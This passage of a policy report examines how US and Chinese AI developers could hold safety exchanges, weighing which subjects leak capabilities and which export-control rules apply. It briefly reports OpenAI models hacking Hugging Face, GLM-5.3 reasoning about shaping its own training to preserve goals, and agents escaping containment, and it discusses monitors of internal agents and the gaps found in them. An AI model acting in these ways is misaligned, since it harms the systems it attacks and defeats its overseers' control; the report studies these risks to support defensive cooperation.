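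Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders and three days after the US Commerce Department had tightened chip restrictions. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) describes a similar contrast.

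BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but does not explain what these are. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest, but not how to define it.

Bessent gave a little more detail on CNBC the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This may be all or part of the "minimum guardrails". If so, they extend the Lima understanding from nuclear weapons to major military operations in general. They would bind armed forces and have little to do with how a company tests a model.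 Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. In AsiaOne's report of his account of the trip, he does not mention a separate session between officials or any agreement on testing. An organiser should ask the Treasury and the Chinese commerce ministry whether officials met and whether they discussed testing, because a session that produced even an informal list of contacts would be more useful than the presidents' statements.

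Bessent also told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. His department might therefore support an exchange that taught Americans how Chinese developers work, but resist one that helped those developers improve.

### Unofficial contact

Private experts have talked for much longer than the two governments. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. In Track II dialogues like this one, participants have no authority to negotiate for their governments. Edelman, a speaker in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), says that the dialogue rests on mutual interest because the governments do not trust each other, and that the wider political relationship has always made progress harder.

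The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior Chinese and Western scientists since 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. The scientists' standing can make such a proposal respectable in Washington and Beijing, but they have no authority to admit visitors to a company's laboratory.

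China's AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in Paris in February 2025, is a network of Chinese institutions that serves as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. An organiser who did not know whom to approach in China could ask the association for introductions, though each company would still decide for itself what to show.

In the expert meetings Geopolitechs describes, the Chinese participants worry mostly about chip restrictions, content rules, copyright and model registration, while the Americans want to talk about catastrophic risks and losing control of AI agents. Chinese experts ask why a country without a federal AI law should lead the conversation on safety, and the Americans reply that state laws and existing consumer rules already apply. Some Americans have suggested cooperating on testing, safety evaluation and standards without sharing core models or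 sensitive technical details.

Some Chinese experts fear that joint evaluations would be used to gather intelligence on China's leading companies. They would probably consider any inspection of a model's code, parameters or training data unacceptable. Yet without such inspection, promises about a model are hard to check. An exchange could avoid part of this dilemma by examining how people work, as nuclear peer reviews do, rather than the model itself.

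Other Chinese scholars have publicly supported technical contact. In May Xiao recommended exchanges on methods for evaluating AI safety, and joint or parallel exercises in which the two countries respond to an imagined emergency. She made a longer case for practical cooperation in September in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favoured exchanges on incident reporting, model evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. But she said that China would not accept a passive role in a review system that the United States had defined alone.

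The organisers could easily meet Cai's condition by scheduling one visit in each direction from the start and having both sides write the questions. An American proposal with a finished checklist would probably fail, even if the checklist were good.

There is little public evidence of direct contact between frontier developers. Geopolitechs reports that companies were among those that kept talking while official dialogue stalled, but does not name them or describe what they discussed. The conversations could have ranged from serious comparisons of safety tests to casual chats at conferences.

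American and Chinese developers have more contact with each other's products than with each other's staff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has reportedly evaluated DeepSeek V4 and judged it about eight months behind the best American models. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because the safeguards on closed American models blocked its requests. Neither case required an agreement between the two governments. Open weights mainly let Americans test Chinese models, rather than the reverse, because the leading American developers keep their strongest models closed.

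The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have asked governments to do more. On 23 September, Amodei proposed to the UN Security Council that governments start with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems to verify one another's commitments. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. But Amodei has also argued that China must not become the dominant AI power, and Chinese state-backed media have accused him of fearmongering. Although Anthropic might want an exchange more than most developers do, it could be an awkward partner for a Chinese company.

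### Getting clearer permission

An exchange can be legal without a specific mandate. American companies can do many things without their government's approval, subject to export controls and other laws. Chinese developers would probably be more reluctant to act without a signal from Beijing. They also have reason to worry about how long American approval would last. Chinese analysts quoted by Geopolitechs fear that Congress or a later administration could use today's cooperation as evidence against China, much as the 1999 Cox Report used the exchanges between weapons laboratories.

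The American–Soviet reactor memorandum of 1988 set up working groups on named technical subjects, which a fire specialist or a metallurgist could cite when asking permission to travel. The passages on AI in the September statements created no such groups, so an engineer at OpenAI or DeepSeek has nothing similar to cite.

The next chance to fill this gap is the meeting between Trump and Xi at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The organisers of an exchange could ask both governments for a sentence welcoming technical exchanges between developers on how they test models before release. The Treasury might accept the sentence because it would closely follow Bessent's words, and it would be short enough to leave the details to the companies. If the leaders did not agree to this, matching letters from the Treasury and the Chinese commerce ministry would be nearly as useful.

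Relying on these two bodies is risky because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks and could be disrupted if those talks collapse. Whether the tariff truce lasts also appears to depend on the Miami meeting. A letter that permitted a first exchange for a fixed period, and did not mention trade, would give the companies some protection if the truce failed.

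## Choosing subjects that do not give away capabilities or secrets

The American managers learned how the Smolensk plant planned its repairs without learning anything about Soviet warheads. Nobody could use a good shift handover to build a weapon, though some officials in Washington worried that better habits at civilian plants would spread to military reactors.

AI developers have a harder problem, because the model that a company sells to banks may also find weaknesses in software and help to train the company's next model. Methods that make the model more dependable often make it better at all of these tasks. For example, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give more like the ones they prefer, to make models safer, but it also improves their performance.

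*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes a much clearer case from the early 1960s, when the United States shared basic designs for coded nuclear locks with the Soviet Union. Such a lock makes a warhead harder to misuse without making it more powerful. Few AI safety methods separate safety from capability as clearly, so the organisers of an exchange have to consider what a rival could learn or copy from each subject.

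### Four risks of cooperating with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in working with a rival on AI safety:

1. The work may make the most advanced models more capable everywhere, which a country might regret even if its rival gained no more than it did.
2. It may help the rival more than it helps the country sharing its knowledge.
3. It may expose secrets about something other than AI. Estimating how much damage a model could do to a power grid, for instance, requires detailed knowledge of the grid.
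4. It may give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then rate four areas of work against these risks. Verification covers ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and standards. Infrastructure covers shared software and computers. Evaluations test what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

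| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

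Protocols are the safest subject because they mostly set down what all the participants already know. Verification is also relatively safe because the two sides can agree beforehand on exactly which claim they will check. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Verification could still give secrets away if an inspector counting chips in a data centre also noticed how the owner guarded the building.

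The ratings are the judgement of 22 researchers rather than measurements, and they cover cooperation between governments and academics as well as companies. Bucknall and colleagues chose not to compare the benefits of the four areas. Those benefits matter for an exchange, since a subject can be safe because it contains little that is new. Two developers could spend a week agreeing on a procedure that both already follow, and neither they nor their governments would learn much.

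### What Anthropic kept out of METR's assessment

A company's refusals to publish information about itself are probably a better guide to what is sensitive than an outsider's rating. METR, a research group that tests AI models and assesses their developers, spent much of the autumn of 2026 measuring how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

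Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report explains that the company let METR state its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say only what kinds of evidence were missing, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A few removals were hard even to describe without revealing the secret information.

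A competitor could use such information. A list of the bottlenecks in Anthropic's research would show another developer which problems to work on. An estimate of algorithmic progress, meaning how much more a developer can get from the same computing power with better methods, would show how large an improvement was possible.

Companies have let METR publish much more about how they control their AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk of agents going wrong inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the report, the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's report on whether one of its models might commit sabotage, and saw five passages that were missing from the public version. These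 few assessments are not conclusive, but they suggest that developers can talk about controlling their agents far more freely than about the speed and methods of their research.

This makes it harder to calm fears of a decisive advantage, because a worried government would most like to know the speed of research. Partway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. If an American research group could not publish this evidence, engineers from DeepSeek would have little chance of seeing it.

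The assessment does suggest how a developer could pass on a conclusion without the evidence, by letting a reviewer see everything and publish only the finding. But METR admits that the public then has to rely on its judgement more than METR would like, and Chinese officials have no particular reason to rely on an American group's judgement. An official in Beijing who read both Anthropic's risk report and METR's review of it could also easily end up more worried than before. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

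### The limits that American analysts propose

Most American analysts who favour talks want to share testing methods and withhold anything that would improve a model. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, calls his version "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He expects each country to work on safety for its own reasons, whatever the other does. Contact would make both better at it and give each some idea of the other's precautions.

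Sheehan accepts that it can be hard to separate testing for a dangerous ability from learning how to create it. His rule of thumb is that Americans should probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Nobody can measure either percentage precisely, but the example helps show why reasonable officials disagree. If the United States expected accidents with Chinese models to cost it an average of $40 billion a year, a technique that cut this by a quarter would save it $10 billion a year. Sharing the technique would then make sense if each of the two extra percentage points of Chinese capability cost the United States less than $5 billion a year. An official who thinks the race is close will put that cost higher and refuse to share the same technique.

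When technical detail is too risky to share, Sheehan would discuss general approaches to testing instead. He argues that even a general conversation shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger. It does show this about the participants, but a reckless company could send excellent safety researchers to every meeting and ignore their advice.

Sheehan also thinks that Americans have something to learn from China, which for several years has required developers to register and test their models. Regulation would be an easy subject for a first meeting, since the rules are public and Chinese engineers could explain what following them involves.

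His Carnegie colleague Scott Singer, who also worked on the Bucknall paper, is more specific about what to leave out. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Singer would let the two sides discuss how to organise red teams, but not how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data or the specialist knowledge they feed into models in fields such as biology. He also notes that Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found its results similar to his company's. Comparing tests gives away less if both countries already run similar ones.

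At Brookings, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander suggest discussing a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and unreliable models that could damage critical infrastructure. The two countries would compare how they test for each danger and how they reduce it, including ways to keep a model inside a safe environment. Chip controls, Chinese access to American models and any pressure on China to stop publishing open-weight models would stay off the agenda. The Carnegie and Brookings proposals are mainly for talks between governments, but a company could apply the same limits.

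A subject's political appeal is a poor guide to whether it is technically safe to work on together. Shortly before the September summit, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, polled 13 experts for ChinaTalk on twelve possible subjects for talks between the governments. Seven had taken part in official dialogues with China and six in unofficial ones. Judging by both feasibility and value, they favoured chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk. Both governments fear these dangers, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint evaluations in some of these fields could pass on sensitive knowledge. The former officials were more pessimistic than the others, and saw a better than even chance of productive talks on only two subjects, nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix security flaws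 in open-source software. Kimmel found the experts through personal contacts and referrals, so the poll is best read as the opinion of 13 well-informed people.

### What a rival would learn and what it could copy

The limits above and what developers have been willing to publish suggest this order, from the easiest subject to share to the hardest.

| Subject | What the rival would learn | What it could copy | Use in a first exchange |
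|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents, once repaired | What failed and how long staff took to notice | Lessons for its own safeguards | Yes |
| Monitoring of a developer's own agents | What kinds of behaviour the developer looks for | Ways to supervise more agents | Yes, without current settings |
| Containment of agents | How the developer isolates and stops them | Designs that make agents safer to use widely | Yes, in general terms |
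| Evaluation methods | How carefully the developer tests | Ways to get more out of a model | Only how to organise tests and check their reliability |
| Safeguards against biological and cyber misuse | Which dangers worry the developer and where its filters are weak | Test questions and specialist knowledge | Only organisation and broad results |
| Model internals | How the model is built | Most of the model, if visitors get its parameters | Only with models that are already public |
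| Training methods | Where the developer's lead comes from | Part of that lead | No |

**Incidents.** Two developers could compare how they found out that an agent had gone wrong, who had the authority to stop it, and whether their records were good enough to reconstruct what it did. None of this would raise a model's test scores. The comparison would also be useful to the governments, whose new incident channel still has no public definition of an incident. Bucknall and colleagues suggest starting with a common definition, then setting rules on how serious an incident must be to be reported and who should receive the report. Existing databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss whatever companies keep private.

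The main precaution is to discuss a fault only after it has been repaired. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for gaps in the system that monitors its internal agents. They found some, and according to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has since patched those that affected systems in use. A Chinese visitor could safely hear about the patched gaps, and might recognise them from their own work.

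**Monitoring.** Bucknall and colleagues think that rivals can cooperate on testing monitoring systems with less risk than on testing the models themselves. But the risk depends heavily on whom the developer is monitoring. A company watches its own agents for signs that they are exceeding their instructions, and its customers for misuse, including attempts to copy its models. A rival that knew which patterns of customer use raised an alarm could avoid them. The exchange should therefore cover the monitoring of agents but not of customers.

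**Containment.** Sharing containment methods could add to a rival's capabilities, because a company that no longer had to worry about agents escaping could run thousands more of them on its research. The subject still belongs on the list, because an escaped agent could attack computers in either country, and developers can discuss how to divide up permissions or halt a system quickly without revealing the layout of their own networks. If security officials insist on removing one of the first three subjects, it should be containment.

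**Evaluation methods.** Testers have to find out the most a model can do, and the techniques they use often work just as well for ordinary customers. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a score to aim for.

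Developers can still compare ways of checking whether test questions have leaked into a model's training data, which inflates its score. They can discuss how independent a red team should be and who can delay a release. Each side could also help the other with its language. An American company, for example, needs to know whether a model that refuses a request in English will also refuse it in Chinese. The two sides could study this using harmless requests or requests about false and biased content.

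**Biological and cyber safeguards.** The organisers will have to resist politicians' enthusiasm for this subject. To explain a filter fully, a developer would have to show what it blocks, and a collection of dangerous biology questions with expert notes on the answers is itself dangerous. Visitors can ask how many specialists worked on the filter, how often outsiders got past it and how long repairs took, but they should not see the questions. Securing open-weight models may suit joint work better. Anyone who downloads such a model can modify it, which makes its safeguards hard to preserve. MacCarthy and Schonander describe securing these models as an unsolved problem that would benefit from collaboration. Chinese developers publish most of the leading ones, so they know the problem well.

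Some researchers try to understand a model by studying its parameters and the calculations inside it. No leading American developer will let a rival do this with its best model, and Chinese experts have rejected inspection of code and parameters too. The two sides could instead apply their methods to the same public model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b or a Chinese open-weight model. Each would learn how good the other's researchers are without seeing anything secret, but would learn very little about the models its government worries about.

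Training methods should stay out of the exchange, but excluding them is a considerable loss because many ways of making a model behave well, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, are training methods. An exchange limited to safe subjects can help developers catch a badly behaved model, but it will do much less to help them train a better-behaved one.

### The distillation accusations

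Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. American companies object when competitors distil their models, because the competitors gain part of a model's ability at a fraction of the cost.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, all of which it attributed to Alibaba, according to *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. These exchanges peaked at nearly 3 million a day and came from more than 3,500 accounts. If those accounts produced the whole total,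 each averaged about 43,000 exchanges, compared with fewer than 700 in the campaigns Anthropic described in February.

The US government made the same accusation that month. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name). The three agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew. They say, for example, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

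The Chinese replies have mostly been about American policy. In September, Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China had warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its models. Kimmel cites a complaint in Chinese state media that Washington had confused AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Neither reply addresses who opened the accounts.

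Outsiders cannot easily check the numbers because the American companies hold the records. The agencies' advisory also puzzlingly lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by the middle of 2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, months after R1 came out. The list may combine several versions of DeepSeek's models. Still, two competing companies and three agencies have made broadly the same accusation, and it would be surprising if it were entirely false.

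The agencies have accused all five of the Chinese developers that an organiser would most likely consider for a first exchange: DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax. The organiser therefore cannot avoid the dispute by inviting only companies that have not been accused. The agencies' list does not include Shanghai AI Lab, which makes the lab an easier partner for discussing testing, but it could not describe what happens inside DeepSeek.

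Distillation gives a rival a model's answers, but it doesn't show how the developer investigates an accident or decides to delay a release. Discussing those practices would therefore add almost nothing to what a distiller could copy. An opponent could object that the exchange would supply exactly the information that distillation leaves out. That is a good reason to exclude training methods and research plans, but a weak reason to refuse to discuss a repaired fault.

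Letting visitors question a closed model is riskier, but they would collect very few answers. A safety test with 10,000 questions would produce about one answer for every 15,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. The host should hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, because the agencies report that distillers particularly want it.

Anthropic argues that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If so, some Chinese models may have capabilities copied from American models but lack their safeguards, and teaching the Chinese developers to build better ones would make everyone safer. Organisers should expect many people at the American companies to object that this rewards theft.

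### Stolen weights and military users

Distillation copies part of a model's ability, whereas stealing its weights, or parameters, gives a thief the whole model. A visit could help a thief even if the visitors never touched a computer, because they might learn where the developer keeps the weights, who has access to them and which checks the staff skip when they are busy.

Bucknall and colleagues think that each developer's own security measures must remain confidential, but that rivals could still work on common standards. Countries have long cooperated on standards for encryption equipment while building their own versions in private. Developers could do the same for hardware that protects weights, or for methods that let a third party confirm that protection is adequate without seeing the weights. The discussion should cover the standard but not how the host applies it. A Chinese company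 that publishes its models will care about protecting weights mainly before release, so it may be less interested in the subject than its American guests are.

The military objection is harder to address. Anthropic warns that foreign laboratories can use copied capabilities in military, intelligence and surveillance systems. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reported in September that Chinese military researchers had used Claude to write 16 tools for suppressing air defences, with Taiwan as the target. This is evidence that the researchers could get help directly from an American product, but not that any particular Chinese developer works for the army. The army also hardly needs a developer's cooperation to use an open-weight model.

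Whatever visitors see may reach their government, so the organisers should ask whether it would matter if their military learned about each subject too. An account of how a company discovered a month-old mistake would have little military use. A detailed method for making agents reliable over several days of independent work would be very useful to a military, even if its author considered it safety research. Chinese officials will want to ask the same question about American developers, which have also sold their models to the US Defense Department.

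### Testing Chinese models without an invitation

Americans can already learn a lot about Chinese models without asking their developers. METR (2025) lists models from Alibaba and DeepSeek among those it had evaluated, and the US government has tested DeepSeek V4. In October 2026 Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. According to Ruberry, Anthropic has also warned that GLM-5.3 rivals its own Mythos at hacking.

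Testing a published model is a better way to judge what it can do than visiting its developer. The testers choose their own questions, repeat them as often as they like and don't have to be polite to the developer.

Published weights don't show whether Zhipu had noticed the behavior Apollo found, or what its managers did about it. They also reveal nothing about a stronger model that the company has kept back. Questions like these justify a visit, and outside test results would be a good place to start. An American group could send Zhipu its findings on GLM-5.3 and ask to compare them with the company's own. If the group had already published its methods, it would give nothing away, and it would learn something from how well Zhipu answered.

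Chinese testers have no such freedom with the best American models. Anthropic announced Mythos in April but did not release it publicly. It gave access through Project Glasswing, a programme that grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Dario Amodei refused a request from a Chinese think tank. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to both Mythos and Fable, a version with safeguards that block sensitive questions. According to Brookings, the government later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but, as of mid-July, still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users.

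The distillation figures suggest that Chinese companies nevertheless know the publicly sold American models very well. But secret access is a bad basis for a safety assessment. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. A Chinese researcher honestly testing a model's safeguards through a disguised account might unknowingly receive altered answers. The researcher might then report that the model was worse or more dangerous than it was, which could alarm Beijing.

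A reciprocal exchange has to account for this difference. If each side lets the other examine its published models, the Americans are offering almost nothing, and the Chinese are offering what anyone can already download. Direct access to the strongest American models is not politically feasible for now, so the American hosts would have to offer records instead. After removing the dangerous test questions, they could share records of how they tested a model already on sale, what went wrong and what they changed before releasing it.

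Open-weight testing also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their model weights. If American officials used an exchange to press the companies to stop, they might reduce the number of dangerous models in circulation, but they would lose their best independent check on what Chinese developers are building.

### The case against sharing anything

Some American policymakers would rather have no exchange. According to Kimmel, they think China has little reason to concede anything in talks and may benefit from dragging them out. The two countries may also use the same words for different things. For example, a "secure and controllable" model could be one that protects its users or one that protects the state. Past promises have also gone badly. In 2015 the two countries agreed not to steal commercial secrets by hacking for the benefit of their companies, but the agreement did not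 last, partly because it depended on intent and neither government trusted the other to judge intent.

Kimmel thinks these points are fair but do not rule out careful cooperation. They count for less against a technical exchange than against a treaty, because an American engineer who hears how a Chinese AI agent escaped has learned something whether or not China keeps any later promise.

The objection about leakage is more serious. American developers have worked on frontier safety for longer, so at first more knowledge would probably flow to China than from it. Sheehan replies that the American lead is not guaranteed and that the next advance in testing may well come from Chinese researchers, who have been inventive with much less computing power. Sheehan may be right, but an official asked to approve a visit in 2027 has to judge what each side knows at that point.

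Much of that knowledge is already public. Bucknall and colleagues found that China had been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, ahead of Britain. Refusing to discuss published methods with DeepSeek would keep very little from it. The difficulty is unwritten know-how, which is also what makes working together in person valuable. Opponents have a strong case against long stays inside an American laboratory, but a much weaker one against a two-day discussion of repaired faults.

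Chinese opponents of these exchanges also have a case. Suppose Zhipu gave American visitors a frank account of an agent that broke into a foreign company's network. Officials in Washington could cite the account as a reason to restrict Zhipu's models, and Zhipu's competitors could show it to customers. The incident report that reveals the least about how to build a model may therefore do the most harm to the developer that wrote it. Zhipu would have good reason to ask who will read the report before agreeing to write it, and American developers, who also face regulators and lawsuits, would want to know the same.

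## What export controls and other laws forbid

No American law forbids an AI developer to meet a Chinese one. The law limits what the two may pass to each other, and the limits depend on who receives it. A lawyer checking a proposed exchange would ask of each agenda item whether American export rules cover it, whether the Chinese company may receive it without a licence, and whether Chinese law lets the company give anything comparable in return.

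### What the American regulations cover

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the main American rules, the Export Administration Regulations. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* gives their basic terms as of August 2026. The regulations cover almost everything in the United States and everything of American origin wherever it is, including software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Meeting in Geneva would not avoid these rules, because an American company's unpublished method is still of American origin there.

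An item can be covered without needing a licence. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, the Commerce Control List, and labels everything else it covers EAR99. A company can usually send an EAR99 item to China without a licence unless the recipient or the intended use is restricted. Most methods for testing and monitoring models are probably EAR99, but methods that involve breaking into computers, making pathogens, encrypting data or designing advanced chips may not be, because the list has entries for all four.

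The regulations do not cover information that does not meet their definition of technology. An account of who can halt a release, or of how long staff took to notice a misbehaving agent, arguably does not meet it, because nobody needs that information to build or run a model. If so, export controls would not apply to much of what a peer review examines. A cautious company could ask BIS for an advisory opinion, but under the regulations it could not treat the opinion as a ruling on whether they cover the information.

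An export can take place without anything crossing a border. An American company that releases technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Talking can be enough, as can letting the person see a screen that reveals the code. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign. American developers employ many Chinese citizens on work visas, so their compliance staff should already know how to check employees' nationality and residency status. A DeepSeek engineer with a Canadian passport would count as Canadian under the deemed-export rule, but an American host who expected the engineer to take the information back to Hangzhou would still be exporting it to China.

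Taking a laptop abroad also exports whatever is on it. The regulations exempt properly encrypted files, unless the owner intentionally stores them in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. American visitors to China should therefore travel with nearly empty laptops. Chinese visitors to the United States should do the same, because the regulations cover items in the country regardless of origin. If a Chinese engineer brought unpublished code to San Francisco, taking it home would technically be an American export.

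### Published work and fundamental research

Unclassified technology and software fall outside the regulations once their owner has made them available to the public without limiting further distribution. Posting a paper on an open website or presenting it at a conference that any interested person can attend is enough. A manuscript also counts as published when its author sends it to a journal's reviewers, the organisers of an open conference or researchers doing fundamental research, provided the author intends it to become public if accepted. Some encryption software remains covered after publication.

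Fundamental research is work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and have not agreed to restrict for proprietary or national-security reasons. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it. *Fundamental Research Exclusion*, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's guidance for its staff, warns that a project loses the exclusion if the researchers give a sponsor the right to approve publication or accept limits on team members' citizenship. A company can also lose the exclusion later if it decides to keep its results private.

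These exclusions suit universities much better than peer review, because WANO's reviews depend on confidentiality and American export law is most lenient towards public information. Two AI developers who signed a confidentiality agreement would normally lose both exclusions for the technical details they exchanged under it. They might still not need a licence, but they would have to classify each item and check each recipient.

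### Restricted companies and users

The recipient matters most if it is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American items. Most of the Chinese AI organisations on the list need a licence for everything the regulations cover, including EAR99 items.

The department listed SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and Yitu in October 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes new controls around the change of administration in early 2025. That January, the department added Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries, saying that their AI research advanced China's military modernisation. In March it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and several subsidiaries of Inspur, a server maker.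 None of these three rounds included DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba or Shanghai AI Lab. The department can add a name at any time, so an organiser should search the list when sending invitations and again just before the visit.

Export restrictions may soon depend on a company's ownership as well. In September 2025 BIS extended them to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, then suspended the change that November as part of a trade truce. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension only until 10 January 2027. A Chinese partner with a listed majority shareholder could become restricted after the organisers invite it but before its engineers arrive.

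China's countermeasures follow the same timetable. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that Beijing extended its suspension of a ban on sending dual-use goods to those organisations for two months from 10 November. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports the same extension for trade and investment restrictions on 11 American organisations. Neither measure targeted a frontier developer, but Beijing could add one to either list.

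Another set of rules restricts what Americans do, even when they hand over nothing that the regulations cover. *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, in the August 2026 text of the federal regulations (eCFR), bars Americans from performing "any contract, service, or employment" without a licence if they know that it may benefit a Chinese military-intelligence body. The exclusion for published information gives no protection here, so an engineer would need a licence even to teach openly published methods to an intelligence unit of the Chinese army, and BIS would start from a presumption of refusal.

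This rule covers only military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction, not every supplier to the Chinese army. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed wider limits, which the August 2026 text does not contain. But under the regulations, a person who is aware that something is highly probable can count as "knowing" it, so an American company cannot protect itself by asking no questions. The organisers should get a written statement from each Chinese participant about any work for military intelligence.

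### Model weights today

American law currently has no export control written specifically for model weights. BIS created one in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It applied only to the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), companies generally had until 15 May to comply. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced it would not enforce the rule.

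The paragraph on model weights stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until BIS formally removed the control on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which contains the repeal, notes that nobody had enforced the earlier rule.

The general rules still apply to unpublished weights of American origin, so giving them to Zhipu would almost certainly need a licence. The government can also act against individual models, as it did with Mythos and Fable in June 2026, when it was not enforcing any general rule on weights. A company planning an exchange should therefore check for orders addressed to it as well as for published rules.

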